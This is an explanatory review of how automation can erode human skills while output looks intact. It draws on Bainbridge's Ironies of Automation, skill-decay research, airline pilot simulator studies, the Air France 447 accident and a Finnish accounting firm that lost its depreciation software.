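# Skill Atrophy Under Automation: Why Work Can Look Intact While Transfer and Error Detection Decline

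## What skill atrophy is and why good output can hide it

Skill atrophy is the weakening, through lack of practice, of a skill that a person once had. For example, a driver who follows satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to find her way across a city she once knew by heart. Much of the literature calls this deskilling. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical literature, lists skill erosion, skill decay and skill fade as other names. It also describes an older sense of deskilling, from the labour theorist Harry Braverman, in which employers break a job into standard tasks that need less expertise. Employers can deskill a job this way without any worker becoming less skilled, so "atrophy" is the clearer word for a change in the person.

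Skills can atrophy wherever a tool does part of a job, whether it is an autopilot, an accounting package, software that marks suspicious patches on a scan or a chatbot that drafts code. The worker gets less practice at the part the tool does. The finished product may still be as good as before or better, because it reflects what the person and the tool can do together, so anyone who judges the worker by the product sees no decline. Natali and colleagues describe the loss as gradual and often imperceptible, which makes it hard to measure.

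Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work the person would have learned it from. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Natali and colleagues use the term upskilling inhibition for much the same thing. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, add mis-skilling, in which a person picks up the tool's errors or biases and carries them into later work.

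Assisted performance is the quality or speed of work done with the tool available, such as the spelling in a letter typed with a spellchecker running. Unaided performance is what the same person manages with the tool switched off: the same writer's spelling in a handwritten note. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, write Q_HA for the first quantity and Q_H for the second, and define a drift rate for the person alone:

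drift = (Q_H at the later date − Q_H at the earlier date) ÷ time between them

Someone whose unaided score falls from 80 to 74 in a year has a drift of −0.5 points a month, yet Q_HA can rise throughout that year. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures in a computer simulation, so their work shows how to record such a divergence but does not estimate how often it happens to people.

Producing ordinary output gives people little practice at transfer and error detection. Transfer is the ability to apply what one has learned to problems unlike those one practised on, as when a cook who learned from recipes makes dinner from whatever is in the fridge. Pan and Bjork (2020) distinguish it from retention, which means keeping knowledge and skill over weeks, months and years. Error detection is the ability to notice when one's own output or a tool's is wrong, as when a shopper sees that the till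 has charged her twice for the milk.

People miss errors in a machine's output in some well-known ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking the evidence. It can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, or commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely than its error rate warrants. Cognitive offloading, a broader term, means handing mental work to an external aid, such as a shopping list or a chatbot, to save effort, and most of it is harmless.

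### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why automation might erode the skills it depends on. It deals mainly with process control, where operators keep an industrial plant's variables at their proper levels, and takes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. That usually means watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

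Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an operator who has spent a long time watching may have become inexperienced again. He will also find it harder to interpret what he sees, since a swinging needle could mean a fault in the plant or his own poor control. She expected diagnosis to suffer as well, because people retrieve frequently used knowledge efficiently, and a working knowledge of a plant develops only when they use it and see the results.

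The operator is needed, though, precisely when something has gone wrong. Conditions are then unusual and call for unusual actions, so he should be more skilled and less busy than average. Instead, he has had little recent practice and suddenly has a lot to do.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions step by step and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement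 was not good enough. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings level until the fault is beyond control. Those steady readings would also hide any decline in the skill of an operator who has had nothing to do.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day worked as well as they did because former manual operators were monitoring them, and she doubted that later generations could have the same skills. It followed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might need the greatest investment in training. Some operators seem to have felt the problem themselves. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

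Bainbridge's argument is mostly reasoning. The studies she cited on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. Her central claim is that monitoring turns experienced operators into inexperienced ones, but she offered no study that tracked the same people before and after automation. One of her points also concerns knowledge of the current state of the process rather than atrophy. Manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in suddenly by an alarm lacks that knowledge and could perform badly for that reason alone, however good his skills are.

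### What practice does for a skill

Research on memory and training supports Bainbridge's assumption that skills fade without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without use, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are) a month and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after roughly six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after roughly thirteen, which suggests that someone out of practice can still look quick for a good while after becoming less accurate. An earlier meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), found a loss of about 1.4 SD after more than a year without use, with larger losses on mental tasks than on physical ones.

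Those rates probably overstate how quickly most people affected by automation lose their skills. They describe people who stopped using a skill, whereas someone who supervises a tool still sees the cases and may do a few by hand. An expert with twenty years' experience has also had more practice than a trainee who has just finished a course. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review experiments going back to the 1920s in which people who kept practising after they had mastered a task forgot less of it.

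Their review also explains why effort in practice matters. It separates performance, which an instructor can observe during training, from learning, which remains later or carries over to new situations. In one experiment, people practised following a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movement. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Similarly, students who read a passage twice recalled more after five minutes than students who read it once and then tried to recall it, but the students who had practised recall remembered more after two days and after a week.

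One explanation, from Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, is that every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall the memory now, and it falls with disuse. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to everything else the person knows, and the Bjorks assume that it never falls. The easier a memory is to recall during practice, the less storage strength the practice adds. On this account, people would learn very little from an answer already on the screen and more from struggling to produce one, even if the struggle made the day's work slower and worse. The theory also implies that much of what looks like lost skill is still stored but hard to recall, and that a little practice would bring it back.

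People are poor judges of this in themselves. The students in the reading experiment predicted that rereading would help them most a week later, and Soderstrom and Bjork describe learners making the same mistake across many tasks, taking present ease as a sign of lasting learning. A worker's feeling that she can still do the job is therefore weak evidence that she can.

A routine can survive after the understanding behind it has faded. If retrieval depends on use, a person's knowledge of each part of a job should fade separately, depending on how often they use it. Someone who makes the same sauce every week rehearses the steps each time, but she has to recall why the butter goes in slowly only when the sauce splits. If a machine now prevents that, she may never need to recall it. Practising on a narrow range of problems has a related effect. In a study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe,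 people learned to find faults in a simulated chemical plant, and those who practised on highly varied problems made more errors in training but later solved more new ones. A tool that handles the odd cases and leaves a person the standard ones would reduce this useful variety.

Asking people about their work can quickly reveal a gap between its quality and their understanding of it. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) relay the case of a second-year hospital resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain its reasoning. This single anecdote does not show whether the resident had forgotten how to reason through such a case, had never learned, or had not bothered to that day.

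### How a better tool can conceal a weaker reviewer

A hypothetical example shows how much output can mislead. A tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks the results and corrects the errors she spots. For simplicity, the example assumes that she never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Tool's errors | Share the reviewer catches | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct output |
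|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 | 96.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 | 98.6% |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 | 99.2% |

If the reviewer's catch rate halves while the tool stays the same, output drops from 98.0% to 96.5%, and a careful manager might notice. But if the tool improves over the same period and makes only 20 errors, output rises to 98.6%, the best the office has ever recorded, even with the reviewer's lower catch rate. The fair comparison is with the 99.2% in the last row, which the office would have reached with the better tool and the reviewer's original skill. That figure doesn't appear in the office's records because the two were never combined.

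The number of errors that get through is the number the tool makes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. Suppose the tool makes 50 errors and the reviewer misses 40% of them, so 20 get through. If the reviewer starts missing 70% but the tool improves to 28 errors or fewer, fewer than 20 get through, and the output hides the reviewer's decline. This lasts only while the tool is used for work it does well. If a new kind of case brings it back to 50 errors, 35 get through instead of the original 20.

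A log of corrections isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer's skill has declined. Six corrections in 1,000 cases could mean that the tool made 20 errors and the reviewer caught 30% of them, or that the tool made 10 and the reviewer caught 60%. Even a real drop in the catch rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer has become less skilled, because the errors a better tool still makes may be subtle ones that the reviewer would always have missed.

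Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". He is probably right about organisations that look only at their output, but those that also test their people's skills can detect it sooner.

### Lost skill, skill never gained, and a failure to check

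The 30% catch rate could have three causes, which reports on the subject often merge. The reviewer may have lost the ability to recognise the errors, which is atrophy. She may never have learned to recognise them, which is never-skilling. Or she may still be able to recognise them but have stopped looking, which is a lapse in checking and can happen on the first day with a new tool. More practice would help with atrophy and teaching would help with never-skilling, but neither does much for a lapse in checking.

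To measure how well a reviewer checks a tool's output, a tester plants errors of constant difficulty, with known correct answers, and counts how many the reviewer catches. Experiments on automation bias, including some with mammogram readers, expose people to wrong advice in the same way. To find out why a reviewer missed an error, the tester gives them a matching case with the tool off. If they solve it alone, they had the skill but did not apply it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) includes a stricter version among its proposed measures, the rate at which wrong advice leads clinicians to change a judgement they had already got right.

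If she also fails with the tool off, she lacks the skill, but this one test cannot show whether she ever had it. To find out, the tester needs her unaided score from before the tool arrived. A drop from that score suggests that she lost the skill, and the evidence is stronger if colleagues who kept working without the tool show no such drop. A beginner has no earlier level for comparison, so evidence of never-skilling has to come from comparing people who learned with the tool to similar people who learned without it, preferably with the two groups assigned at random.

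Where nobody recorded a baseline, Greengrass suggests watching how fast the skill comes back. In memory experiments, people relearned forgotten material faster than they learned new material, even when they could not recall or recognise what they had forgotten. Greengrass therefore predicts that a clinician who has lost a diagnostic skill will recover it quickly after some exposure, while one who never formed it will not. Researchers have yet to test this in clinicians who use AI. A tool-off test is also practice, so it may restore some of the skill it is meant to measure. *Procedural skill retention and decay* similarly separates retention from relearning, because the first few cases show what the person had kept, while an average over a long session may show how quickly the skill returned.

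A test of transfer has to take the tool away and also include problems unlike those the person has been handling, because people can pass a test of familiar cases on routine alone. Greengrass expects early loss of diagnostic skill to appear as confusion between similar conditions, with a drift towards the more typical one. A test that uses only textbook examples would miss this.

A poor tool-off score can also have causes other than lost knowledge. People used to step-by-step prompts may keep working one step at a time after the prompts are gone, even though planning ahead would now work better. People also tend to ask for the most help with their hardest cases, as Greengrass notes, so the heaviest users of a tool may score worst partly because they had harder cases. A comparison of heavy and light users needs to account for the difficulty of their cases and their initial skill.

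## Airline pilots: hand-flying survives better than thinking ahead

Flight simulators make the tool-off test easy to run because an experimenter can switch off the autopilot, plant a faulty instrument and record every deviation without endangering anyone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call aviation the best-established template for skill loss under automation. They write that pilots can still handle the aircraft but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. They cite one experiment for this pattern, which tested 16 pilots.

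### What the automation does on a normal flight

Before departure, the pilots enter the route into the flight management computer as a list of waypoints (named positions) with altitudes and speeds. In the air, the computer tracks the aircraft's position, calculates distances, times and fuel, and moves on to the next leg at each waypoint. The autopilot works the controls to follow the route, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director automates only part of the flying. It calculates the necessary control movements and displays them for a pilot to make by hand. On the Boeing 747-400, another system monitors for failures, alerts the pilots to them and recommends what to do.

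*Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) gives an example of the thinking that automation can replace. An aircraft at 39,000 feet has to cross a waypoint at 16,000. At 2,000 feet a minute, the descent takes 11.5 minutes. If the aircraft covers 5.5 nautical miles a minute, it must start down 63.25 miles before the waypoint. The flight management computer can calculate this and fly the descent, or the pilot can make a rough estimate, start down about 75 miles out and keep checking whether the aircraft is on track to cross the waypoint at the right altitude.

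The crew still program the computer, deal with air traffic control and change the plan when the weather or the controller requires it. Under their procedures, they must also check the automation, for instance by comparing a new course with the chart. Most pilots fly part of each trip by hand, usually near the ground. But a pilot who follows the flight director practices moving the controls and gets very little practice at working out how to move them.

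### Sixteen pilots with the automation switched off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested seven captains and nine first officers who flew the 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew for about five hours in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, arriving at Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A second 747 pilot sat beside them and did routine tasks on request, but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

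The researchers tested hand-flying by having the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: with all the automation on, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand from the basic instruments alone, which pilots call flying on raw data. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the course needle to the end of its scale. They tested navigation by taking away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to find their way with charts and radio beacons. Finally, they secretly disabled the failure warnings and introduced three faults: an altimeter that lagged, a heading indicator that read wrong, and a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

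| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the assigned course on arrival, on raw data | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned altitude on arrival, on raw data | 5 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned speed on arrival, on raw data | 7 of 48 |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |
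| Keep out of a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots missed 4 of 48 speeds and 1 of 48 altitudes on arrival. They were somewhat less accurate by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant. The few who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the approach. Their worst hand-flying was in the climb after a broken-off approach, when they missed 12 of 32 speeds using the flight director and autothrottle. They missed only 2 of 32 on raw data, so partial automation seems to have hindered them.

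Navigation went much worse, and only one pilot completed it without a significant error. The problem was that pilots failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next, although all but one could tune the beacon. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong with the faulty instruments, but they were less reliable at finding out what. Five of the 16 never compared the lagging altimeter with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the standard remedy is to lower the nose. Fourteen of the 16 lowered it at the first warning, but half the group went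 on to trigger between 4 and 13 warnings. This fault left no reliable speed reading in the cockpit, so it may be hard even for well-practised pilots.

The results suggest that manual skills last longer without practice than cognitive ones, but the pilots may also have been better at hand-flying because they still did some of it. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, while none practised navigating by radio beacon. However, only two ever practised without the flight director, and the pilots' raw-data flying was still fairly good. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They practised neither aircraft control nor procedures during that time, yet their control held up well while their memory for procedures deteriorated. This fits the pattern in Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis.

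Nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the size of any decline is unknown. All of them remembered considerable training with radio beacons, which makes atrophy more likely than never having learned the skills. A missed speed is hard to compare with a misread chart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced pilots can struggle when they have to navigate and diagnose faults themselves, but weaker evidence that automation caused the whole problem.

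### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Pilots could keep their navigation skills without switching off the automation if watching it closely counted as practice. Casner and colleagues tested this by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally, or something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the flight management computer on and 5% of the time without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76).

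The researchers suspect that these pilots lost the skill because they had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer was navigating. But they measured attention and errors on the same day, so a pilot who was tired or easily distracted would score badly on both without having lost any skill. With 16 pilots, a few like that could produce much of the correlation.

In the companion experiment, however, pilots thought ahead more when they used more automation, as designers had promised. Casner and Schooler had 18 pilots fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport, let them choose how much automation to use and asked each of them eight times what they were thinking about. When the computer managed the descent, 56% of their thoughts were about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, compared with 29% when they managed it themselves. Their minds did not wander more at the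 higher level of automation, where 18% of thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 21% at the lower level.

How the flight was going mattered more. Pilots' minds wandered 21% of the time when they were on course to meet their altitude and speed targets and 7% when they were missing them. Their minds wandered 25% of the time when nobody was touching the automation's controls and only 2% when someone was. Letting one's mind wander in a quiet moment may be sensible, and these pilots seemed to choose their moments well. But nearly every moment is quiet when the system is reliable, which is a problem for skill. Casner and Schooler suggest that the automation could give pilots small tasks to keep them involved, and they cite an earlier study in which even a perfunctory conversation about where the aircraft was restored pilots' awareness of their position.

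### Recent practice and precise flying

Other researchers are less reassuring about hand-flying skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline fly an approach by hand on raw data. Long-haul pilots flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots two or three. Recent flying practice predicted precision better than total experience or the time since flight school.

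The airline chose the pilots, which avoided skewing the result towards keen volunteers. The sample included captains and first officers from both fleets, so the researchers could separate the effect of long-haul flying from that of rank, but not from that of the aircraft. The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots a much heavier A340, which Airbus designed to handle like the A320 but which is not identical. Flying style may also have affected the results. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and found that long-haul pilots more often held a steady small error where short-haul pilots kept correcting. Some long-haul pilots may have been tolerating deviations they could have removed.

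Even so, some of the deviations were too large to be explained by flying style. In Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains were also about 20 years older. The two studies probably share many pilots, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

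Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided the problem of different aircraft by testing 66 pilots who all flew the Boeing 737 for one low-fare airline. They flew an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no automation, then had to break it off because they could not see the runway. An examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak, though all had just passed their annual check. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily, with total flying hours taken into account. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Total hours alone did not predict performance. Pilots with long careers on older, less automated aircraft used the controls more smoothly but did not fly more accurately.

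Practice may not explain all of that correlation. Pilots usually have some choice about when to disconnect the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may enjoy doing it more. Ebbatson also compared practice with dozens of measures, so a few of the weaker correlations could be due to chance. An experiment that assigned some pilots to extra hand-flying would test the effect of practice better than any of these comparisons.

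Casner's team and the European researchers disagree partly because they measured errors differently. Casner's team counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the European researchers measured small deviations continuously. A pilot could therefore become less precise by the European measure and make no errors by the American one. This does not fully explain the disagreement, however. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported that 30 US airline pilots flying five basic manoeuvres on raw data scored, on average, below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. They did best on take-offs and worst on holding patterns, which pilots rarely if ever fly on raw data in service. All 30 had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a demanding sequence of this kind on raw data. Gillen found no difference between pilots of large long-haul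 aircraft and the rest, which counts against a simple effect of recent landings. But with only 12 pilots in the long-haul group and a five-point scale, he could have missed a modest difference.

These studies don't contradict the finding that hand-flying survives better than thinking ahead, since none of them tested navigation or diagnosis separately. But they do show that hand-flying can decline too. Experienced pilots can usually still control an airliner without automation, but many do it less accurately when they are out of practice. The two skills are also harder to separate than the 747 experiment suggests. The expert pilots Ebbatson interviewed described hand-flying as largely a matter of predicting what the aircraft would do next.

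### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) gives a more complicated account of the crash, which people often cite as the classic case of lost flying skill.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became wrong. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode with less protection against a stall. The copilot in the right-hand seat took control and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several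 times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

The reading on the left-hand display had already recovered after 29 seconds, when the aircraft was about 50 knots slower. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and the copilot responded with high engine power and more nose-up inputs. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

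The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, though the aircraft was still deeply stalled and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. None of the three men identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

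BEA attributed part of this to training. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise with unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but neither had trained at high altitude in that procedure or in hand-flying. They had also had little exposure to stall warnings. At 35,000 feet, an airliner responds more sharply to the controls and has a narrower range of safe speeds than it does near the ground, so skill from ordinary landings may not transfer. For the copilot at the controls, who had flown Airbus airliners since joining Air France's fleet in 2004, never-skilling therefore seems a better description than atrophy, at least for this task.

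He also had little recent practice, with 61 hours of flying and one landing in the previous 30 days. That is consistent with atrophy, but the investigators had no measure of his earlier hand-flying skill, and more landings would not have taught him to handle a stall in cruise. Lost skill also cannot explain the ice in the probes or a stall warning that stopped during a stall. BEA also listed unclear instrument displays, poor division of work between the copilots and the surprise of the failure among the causes.

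The last fault in the 747 experiment was similar to the Air France one, so the two can be roughly compared. Nearly all the pilots in the experiment also followed false airspeeds until they got a stall warning. The Air France crew differed in how it responded. Most of the simulator pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, though they knew they were in an experiment and the accident had already made the danger well known.

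### Rules on practice, and the safety record

Regulators have long required pilots to stay in practice. In the United States, a pilot's privilege to fly on instruments lapses after six months without instrument flying. Such rules deal with pilots who stop flying, and an airline pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on easily satisfies them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed that gap in a January 2013 safety alert, in which it reported an increase in handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In November 2022, it issued an advisory circular on flightpath management, with guidance on hand-flying, using automation and monitoring the aircraft. Both documents are advisory, but since March 2019 binding rules have required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall, to fly by hand without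 reliable airspeed and to hand-fly instrument departures and arrivals.

This training deals directly with the failures in the Air France accident but does less for everyday navigation. Casner and colleagues recommended regular practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, possibly on ordinary computers. They doubted that hand-flying with the flight director was enough to maintain a pilot's instrument scanning. They also found that pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with the planted faults. This may be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which pilots learn to recognise without getting better at diagnosing new ones. *Flying the Needles* proposed that airlines let long-haul pilots alternate between long and short routes to give them more landings.

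Any case for switching the automation off more often has to account for how safe flying has become. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Automation spread through airline cockpits over those decades, along with better engines, collision and terrain warnings, and lessons from earlier accidents. Their effects can't be separated using the overall death rate, but the size of the drop makes it very unlikely that skill loss has cancelled out the gains.

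Pilots can still become worse at flying without automation while passengers become safer, because the automation rarely fails in a way that requires those skills. Gillen reported that at one airline in his study, failures had forced crews back to raw instrument data twice in ten years, and both crews landed safely.

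## An accounting firm that lost its software and found the knowledge gone

Airline crews seldom fly without automation, and then for one flight at most, but in 2015 a Finnish accounting firm gave up an automated system permanently. Its accountants found that they could no longer do some of the work the system had done for them. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a theory of how the loss came about. The researchers call the firm AccComp and use pseudonyms for everyone in it. It had nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit they studied kept the books of other companies.

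### What the software did

The work concerned fixed assets, which are things a company owns and uses for years, such as buildings, vans and machinery. A company usually spreads the cost of a fixed asset over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's own accounts can differ from the amount it claims on its tax return. If the accounts show €10,000 of depreciation on a machine this year and the company claims only €6,000 for tax, the unclaimed €4,000 stays "on the shelf", and someone has to keep track of it. If nobody tracks it and the same thing happens five years in a row, that one machine leaves an unexplained gap of €20,000, and a large client may have many machines. The law and the tax office's guidance gave little practical help with the forms, so accountants learned mostly by doing the work.

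AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialist program. An accountant entered an asset's price and the method of depreciation, and the program calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, allocated the differences between them, and filled in a report that looked exactly like the tax office's form. It also produced explanations that accountants could send if the tax office had questions. The vendor updated the program when the law changed. Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

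The sources disagree on how long the firm used the software. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote "over a decade", and Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* repeated that figure in June 2026. The 2023 paper dates the software's use from 2008 to 2015, or seven years, which is probably right. *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (2019), by Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, also gives seven years.

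### What went wrong without it

The program was working well when AccComp dropped it. Senior managers wanted every function on one accounting system. The system they chose had no special features for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The managers did not realise how much the old program did. The accountants asked for some of its features in the new system, but they had trouble saying which ones they needed. One accountant recalled talk of leaving out a "luxury feature" that turned out to be the allocation of depreciation differences.

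Nobody then did the allocation by hand. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The accountant who remembered the "luxury feature" said it had taken a year to notice the problem. According to the 2018 account, nobody had done the allocations for two years. AccComp had to hire the vendor's consultants to trace the missing differences and produce correct tax reports. A client asked how it could trust the firm's figures, and one accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not fixed them.

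Several times, the accountants also did not know how to calculate or report depreciation. When Carol, who ran the unit and knew the work well, asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, she was told they came from the program's report.

The missed allocation is the most serious of these failures, because the accountants were no longer aware of the step. Amy, one of the accountants, said, "We kind of didn't even know" that the program did it. People who don't know a calculation is necessary have no reason to look it up or ask for help, as they could if they had only forgotten how to do it. They can also check every figure on the page without finding the mistake.

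### How the researchers pieced the story together

The researchers came across the case by chance. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at AccComp about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with fixed assets now that the program was gone. The researchers then interviewed two people at the vendor, and in 2017 and 2020 they interviewed the most involved staff again. They also spoke to a director of the national association of accounting firms. The 25 interviews, with 16 people, took about 25 hours in total. In the follow-ups, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee raised it, and they challenged answers that did not make sense.

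Only four of the 16 had experienced the loss themselves, and they had started with different levels of skill. Sue had been at the firm for 15 years and had done the work by hand before the program arrived. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Amy had never had the manual skills, and that the program may have stopped her from forming them. Mary had been there five years in 2016, so the program was already running when she joined. She and Amy knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points as Sue had. The 2023 paper uses "skill erosion" for both a loss of knowledge and a failure to develop it. In the terms used here, Sue's case looks like atrophy, while Amy's is mostly never-skilling and Mary's probably is too, so it is only partly true that the accountants "forgot" how to do their jobs.

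### The loop in the individual worker

To explain the loss, the researchers drew a diagram of feedback loops, adapted from a pattern described by the management writer Peter Senge. In this pattern, people relieve a problem with a quick fix and neglect the lasting remedy, as when a tired person drinks more coffee instead of sleeping. At AccComp, the problem was a tedious and difficult task. The quick fix was the program, and the lasting remedy was to become good at the task, which takes years.

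The loop for an individual accountant runs like this:

more reliance on the program → more complacency → less attention to the task → less skill → a harder task → more reliance on the program

The first link, from reliance to complacency, depended on the program being very good. Before 2008, errors in the tax reports were frequent, and the accountants often dealt with the tax office about them. The program eliminated the errors and most of the queries. Sue saw no danger in relying on it, "because it worked". The accountants could also press a key to have the program explain its calculations. They rarely did, but the researchers think that knowing they could made them more comfortable relying on it.

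Complacency then reduced the accountants' attention, which the interviews describe in the most detail. The accountants stopped following how the software turned the figures they entered into a report. They stopped keeping up with tax law because the vendor did that for them, and Amy recalled often tuning out in the firm's training sessions. They also stopped examining reports before sending them to the tax office, though they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office had a question, Mary copied the program's explanation into her reply without much thought. This last habit was a lapse in checking, which is not in itself a loss of skill.

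As Bainbridge would have expected, without attention and practice Sue forgot some of what she had known, and none of the accountants learned much about rules that had since changed. As their skill fell, the task became harder. An accountant who is out of practice has to work out an unusual depreciation from the instructions instead of judging it quickly. But this extra difficulty stayed hidden as long as the program did the work.

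There is much less evidence for the final link, in which the harder task makes people rely on the program more. The accountants seem to have handed over nearly everything fairly early, so their reliance had little room to grow. After the program was gone, they pleaded with managers to automate the work again, which fits the theory. But the team leader, John, had been just as keen on the program in 2008, when he understood the task well, simply because it saved so much time. If that link is missing, skill still declines, but the decline does not speed itself up.

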